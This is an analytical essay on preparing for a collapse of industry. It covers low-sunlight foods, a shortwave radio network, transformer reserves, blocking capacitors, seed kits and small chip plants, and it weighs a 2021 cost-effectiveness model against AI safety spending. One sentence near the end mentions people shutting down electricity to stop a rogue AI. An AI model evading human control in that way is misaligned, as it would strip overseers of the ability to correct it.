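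Richards's plan depends on pipelines, steelworks and power stations, so it would be useless in a long blackout. A large nuclear war could block sunlight with soot and disrupt industry at the same time. According to JuanGarcia, ALLFED's median expectation for a war between NATO and Russia is 30 million tonnes of soot, which would cut yields by about 35 percent, and disruption of a third to a half of the world's industry, which would cut them by about 20 percent. If the two losses multiply, the harvest would be 0.65 × 0.8, or 52 percent of normal. ALLFED wanted $80,000 for another year of research on such combined disasters.

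Its other plans were similarly cheap:

- $100,000 to grow crops in chambers that imitate a nuclear winter
- $200,000 to $600,000 for a field trial of the same kind
- $80,000 to plan how to protect vital industries in an extreme pandemic, for example with ventilation, germicidal lamps and temporary housing for workers
- $30,000 to keep students working on ways to convert cars into emergency sources of power and transport.

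ALLFED (2023) had already published outlines of national response plans for the United States, Australia and Argentina. But JuanGarcia acknowledges that the policies and markets needed to feed people using ALLFED's technical work do not exist yet.

### Radios and instructions

Denkenberger and colleagues propose a shortwave radio network to tell people about recovery plans, because shortwave signals can cross oceans without cables or satellites. Ten large two-way stations would broadcast to 4,000 small receivers, each with backup power, a laptop and a printer. The owners would keep the equipment unplugged so that an electromagnetic pulse could not reach it through the grid. The researchers estimate that the network would cost $5 million and that 80 percent of the world's people would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor transport.

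That is about 1.6 million people per receiver. Somebody would have to copy each printed page thousands of times and carry the copies from village to village, and people would have to believe them. The first message would be that a plan exists and there is no need to panic. The next would give instructions for treating water, keeping warm and converting a car to be pulled by cattle or horses. Amateur radio operators might help. Perhaps 1.5 million worldwide have shortwave licences, but nobody knows how many keep a spare set unplugged.

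For the longer recovery, people would need instructions for making tools. The Open Source Ecology project has drawn up blueprints of essential machines that people could build from basic materials. Denkenberger and colleagues want people with as little training as the likely users to test all such instructions, which seems wise because ordinary manuals leave out so much tacit knowledge. An archive can also depend on the technology it is meant to restore. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The film needs no power to survive, but the code is useless without working computers.

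### Spares and shields for the grid

Large transformers are the obvious thing to stockpile, since a buyer can wait more than three years for one (Seattle DJC, *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*). They can cost up to $10 million each, plus hundreds of thousands to move. *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), from the US government's audit office, GAO, found that these costs stop some utilities from keeping spares. At $10 million each, 300 spares would cost $3 billion. The price may now be higher. *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* (Jereza, 2026) reports that some transformers have become four to nine times as expensive in five years.

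American utilities already share spare grid equipment through two schemes, but these mostly serve large companies and leave out cooperatives and most publicly owned utilities (Giamo, 2026). In *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid*, Giamo proposes a reserve modelled on Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals that the Trump administration announced in February 2026. A federal bank would lend the money, and utilities and manufacturers would pay a fee for guaranteed access. Members could take equipment for routine use if they replaced it, which would keep the stock up to date.

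Another idea is a virtual reserve, which *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (Offutt, 2026) lists among the options for Congress. The government sets a quota and buys whatever part of it the market does not. If the quota were 1,000 transformers and utilities ordered 700, the government would buy the other 300. Utility Dive reports that the government would probably sell them when prices were high, which would smooth the industry's booms and slumps. That would encourage manufacturers to expand, but the reserve would help little in a disaster in the next few years, because with demand as strong as it is now, utilities would buy the whole quota and the government would own no spares.

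While factories are full, every transformer bought for a physical reserve lengthens the wait for someone who needs one today. More factories and fewer custom designs would therefore help both ordinary customers and disaster planners. The Energy Department plans to spend up to $375 million on these changes. Jereza expects the spending to shorten waits by up to 10 percent, which is less than four months of a three-year wait.

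Protecting existing transformers might be cheaper than replacing them. A blocking capacitor between a transformer and the ground lets alternating current through but stops the nearly steady current that a solar storm or the slow part of a nuclear pulse drives along power lines. *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), by the campaign group Secure the Grid, estimates that fitting these devices to about 6,000 American transformers would cost $4 billion, or about $670,000 each. The report promotes one company's device by name, and its warning that the next extreme storm could kill millions goes beyond the evidence on storms. An earlier GAO assessment found that such devices worked in operational tests but that few utilities had installed them.

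They would not stop the fast part of a pulse. The industry's researchers recommend shielded cables, surge protectors and better grounding for that part, according to Daily Energy Insider's *EPRI report says existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses*. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting against both storms and pulses would cost roughly $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion for the world, and more if the protection also covered cyberattacks.

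### Seed

After a nuclear war, farmers would need crop varieties that ripen in short, cool summers. A team at Pennsylvania State University simulated maize at 38,572 sites and found that the world crop would fall by anywhere from 7 percent after a small war to 80 percent after the largest, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. The researchers suggest "agricultural resilience kits" of seed chosen for each region's likely climate, ScienceAlert reports. The kits are only a proposal so far and have no published price.

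Nobody could store enough seed for every field. Maize alone would take about 4 million tonnes, because farmers sow roughly 20 kilograms per hectare on about 200 million hectares. But even a poor harvest of 2 tonnes from one hectare would supply seed for 100 more, so seed kits for 1 percent of the land, or 40,000 tonnes, could in principle restock the rest after one season. The kits would have to contain varieties that breed true, because seed saved from modern hybrids gives smaller harvests. The Norwegian seed vault on Spitsbergen stores samples of about 500 seeds each, which help plant breeders but would sow only a garden.

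Denkenberger and colleagues reject the simpler idea of storing years' worth of food because it would cost too much, take many years to build up, and worsen malnutrition in the meantime.

### Small chip plants and large subsidies

In the Hacker News discussion, Vardump wanted research into making small batches of chips from simple inputs. Parts of this have already been done. In 2021 an American student, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with 100 transistors in a garage, using second-hand equipment. Japanese government researchers have developed a "minimal fab", a line of machines, each about 30 centimetres wide, that process half-inch wafers without a clean room. They aimed to build a plant for about a thousandth of the price of a large one.

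Such a plant could make simple controllers for a hospital or a substation. It would still need purified silicon, gases and chemicals from outside, so it would be most useful where trade had broken down but some chemical industry survived. No government appears to have estimated the cost of a network of small plants as insurance against a collapse.

Governments have spent far more on ordinary chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to subsidise plants, along with a tax credit. TSMC received $6.6 billion of that subsidy for its Arizona site. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise €43 billion in public and private money.

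Before the CHIPS Act passed, consultants estimated that $50 billion of incentives could bring 19 advanced plants to the United States in ten years, twice as many as would be built without them. Full self-sufficiency would require over $400 billion of incentives and cost a total of more than $1 trillion, according to BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*. If every region tried it, chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. BCG advised governments to aim for enough plants to supply defence and critical infrastructure.

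The same product formula gives a rough test of the subsidies. Bloomberg's economists expect a war over Taiwan to cost the United States 6.6 percent of GDP in the first year, or about $2 trillion. If the chance of war were 1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year. A $50 billion law that reduced the loss by a tenth would save $2 billion a year and pay for itself in 25 years. The 1 percent is a guess, and not all of the loss comes from chips, but American subsidies on this scale look defensible, though $400 billion would be much harder to justify.

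Supporters of recovery capacity therefore do not need to oppose the chips laws. Denkenberger and colleagues' basic programme costs about $30 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of the American law. Only the expensive measures, such as protecting the world's grids, would compete with chip plants for money.

### Which programme helps in which disaster

| Programme | War over Taiwan | Nuclear war | Long blackout | Severe pandemic |
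|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-sunlight foods | No | Yes | No | No |
| Farming without industry | No | Yes | Yes | If industry stops |
| Shortwave network | No | Yes | Yes | If telephones fail |
| Spare transformers | No | Outside bombed areas | If transformers burn out | No |
| Blocking capacitors | No | Against the slow part of a pulse | Against storms, not cyberattacks | No |
| Seed kits | No | Yes | Only if varieties suit low-input farming | No |
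| Clean air and housing for key workers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Archives of practical knowledge | No | If recovery takes decades | If recovery takes decades | If recovery takes decades |
| Small chip plants | For essential parts | If chemicals are available | After power returns | If trade stops |
| Large chip subsidies | Yes | Only if the plants and their suppliers survive | No | No |

### The cost-effectiveness model of 2021

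Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate how much good $30 million or so of preparation would do. They measured the benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of everything people might achieve from now on. A collapse could reduce that potential if civilisation never recovered, or recovered with worse values. The researchers ran two versions. Model 1 uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of a conference audience, and Model 2 uses Anders Sandberg's. The main inputs, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and the average in brackets, are:

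| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing nearly all industry | 0.01–1% (0.3%) | 0.05–0.15% (0.09%) |
| Fall in long-term potential if that happens | 3–30% (16%) | 5–10% (7%) |
| Share of that fall preparation removes | (40%) | 1–5% (3%) |
| Cost | $10–70 million ($30 million) | $5–150 million ($50 million) |
| Years the plan stays useful | 10–50 (25) | 5–50 (20) |

Both versions also cover a smaller disaster that disables a tenth of industry. A computer draws 32,000 values from each range and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible answers.

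Multiplying the averages gives results close to the published ones. In Model 1, a global loss has a 0.3 percent chance each year and would reduce long-term potential by 16 percent, and preparation removes 40 percent of that reduction. A year of preparation therefore preserves 0.019 percent of long-term potential. The corresponding figures for the smaller disaster are 3, 13 and 12 percent, which adds 0.047 percent. The total is 0.066 percent, and the published average is 0.07 percent. In Model 2, the global loss alone gives 0.0009 × 0.07 × 0.03, or 0.00019 percent, and the published figure is 0.00017 percent.

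The two versions therefore differ by a factor of about 400. For the global loss they differ by a factor of 100, mostly because they disagree about the share that preparation removes. The audience's answers imply 40 percent, while Sandberg's estimate is 3 percent. The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject at Effective Altruism Global, a 2018 conference in San Francisco. They chose among broad ranges, and the researchers turned each range into one number. If someone thought a collapse would destroy between 10 and 100 percent of humanity's future, the researchers recorded 30 percent. Sandberg's 3 percent seems easier to defend because nobody has tested the plans.

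The results also depend on how quickly the returns diminish. The researchers assume that the benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. They estimate past spending at under $100,000. A dollar spent after the first $100,000 does 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth dollar. This makes early spending look very valuable, but if $1 million had already been spent, the next dollar would do only a tenth as much good.

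### The comparison with AI safety

To make the result easier to interpret, the paper compares it with the value of spending one more dollar on safety research for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do everything people can) after $3 billion has already been spent.

| Chance that preparing for lost industry does more good per dollar | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First dollars | over 99% | 99% |
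| Average over the programme | 95% | 76% |
| Last dollars | 88% | 50% |

In Model 2, preparation does only a fifth as much good on average as AI safety, which the 76 percent does not show. The average for AI safety is higher because its estimate includes a small chance of an enormous benefit. The researchers also found that AI safety beat the first dollars spent on preparation only when they made seven inputs pessimistic at once in Model 1, or four in Model 2.

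The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 the paper described AI as generally limited to specific tasks, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2026 a single model can write software, prove theorems and operate computers. This weakens the paper's argument that preparing for lost industry was more urgent because a solar storm could come at any time, while dangerous AI seemed further off. A plan whose benefits are spread over 25 years is also worth less if AI transforms the world well before then.

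The $3 billion was an assumption about future spending, and under the logarithmic rule the value of the next dollar is sensitive to it. Money has since moved away from ALLFED towards AI, so by the same rule a dollar for ALLFED is now relatively more valuable. The comparison also understates how much the two dangers overlap. JuanGarcia counts AI-enabled cyberattacks among the possible causes of a collapse of industry, and the paper itself mentions that people might shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Safety research would reduce the chance of such events, and preparation would reduce the number of deaths if they happened anyway.

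### Objections

A government that believed its people could survive a nuclear winter might be more willing to risk war, and companies that knew of a backup plan might put off protecting the grid. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that a plan could also discourage a terrorist who wanted to destroy civilisation. In their Model 1, these effects can lower or raise the effectiveness of preparation by up to about 3 percent. Model 2 doesn't include them.

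One objection to preparing is that a false sense of safety would raise the chance of the disaster. If preparation removes a share *m* of the loss but raises the chance by a relative share *h*, it does net harm when *h* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). With Sandberg's 3 percent for *m*, a relative rise of just over 3 percent in the chance would cancel the whole benefit. With the audience's 40 percent, it would take a rise of 67 percent. It seems very unlikely that a president would go to war because of 4,000 radio receivers, and preparing does not change the chance of a solar storm. The objection is more serious for large, visible civil defence programmes, which an enemy might take for preparations to strike first.

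Plans can also fail when the institutions responsible for them fail. Officials change jobs and forget, so Denkenberger and colleagues set aside money to brief the new ones. Moving people from cities to where the food is would need advance agreements between regions, which might refuse to honour them in a famine. This is a good reason to favour measures that don't depend on a working government, such as seed in local barns, printed instructions and amateur radios. Spare transformers are less robust, because moving a load of several hundred tonnes takes a working railway, a crew and someone to decide which city gets it.

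Denkenberger and colleagues agree that avoiding a nuclear war or a grid failure would be better than recovering from one. But governments and charities already spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, and protecting the world's grids would cost about $100 billion. Even if that protection removed the entire loss, it would remove only 1 percent per billion dollars. Sandberg estimates that $50 million spent on preparation would remove 3 percent of the loss, which is 60 times as much per dollar. The advantage would shrink quickly after the first $50 million, since more radios and handbooks would add little, and further money would then do more good in protecting the grid.

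Finally, most of the figures come from people who want the measures adopted. All four researchers behind the 2021 model have ties to research on the loss of industry. The paper notes in response that two of them have also published on AI safety and that one version drew on outside opinion, but that opinion came from an audience Denkenberger's side had just addressed. The Unjournal's independent reviewers have evaluated a related model by the same team, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, but that model covers food after a loss of sunlight.

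The probabilities are more likely to be biased than the prices, because anyone can check the prices by asking for quotes. An experiment could also partly measure the share of the loss that preparation prevents. For less than the price of one large transformer, a group with no stake in the result could give the instructions to a few hundred volunteers, cut off their power and fuel for a month, and count how many kept themselves in clean water and heat.
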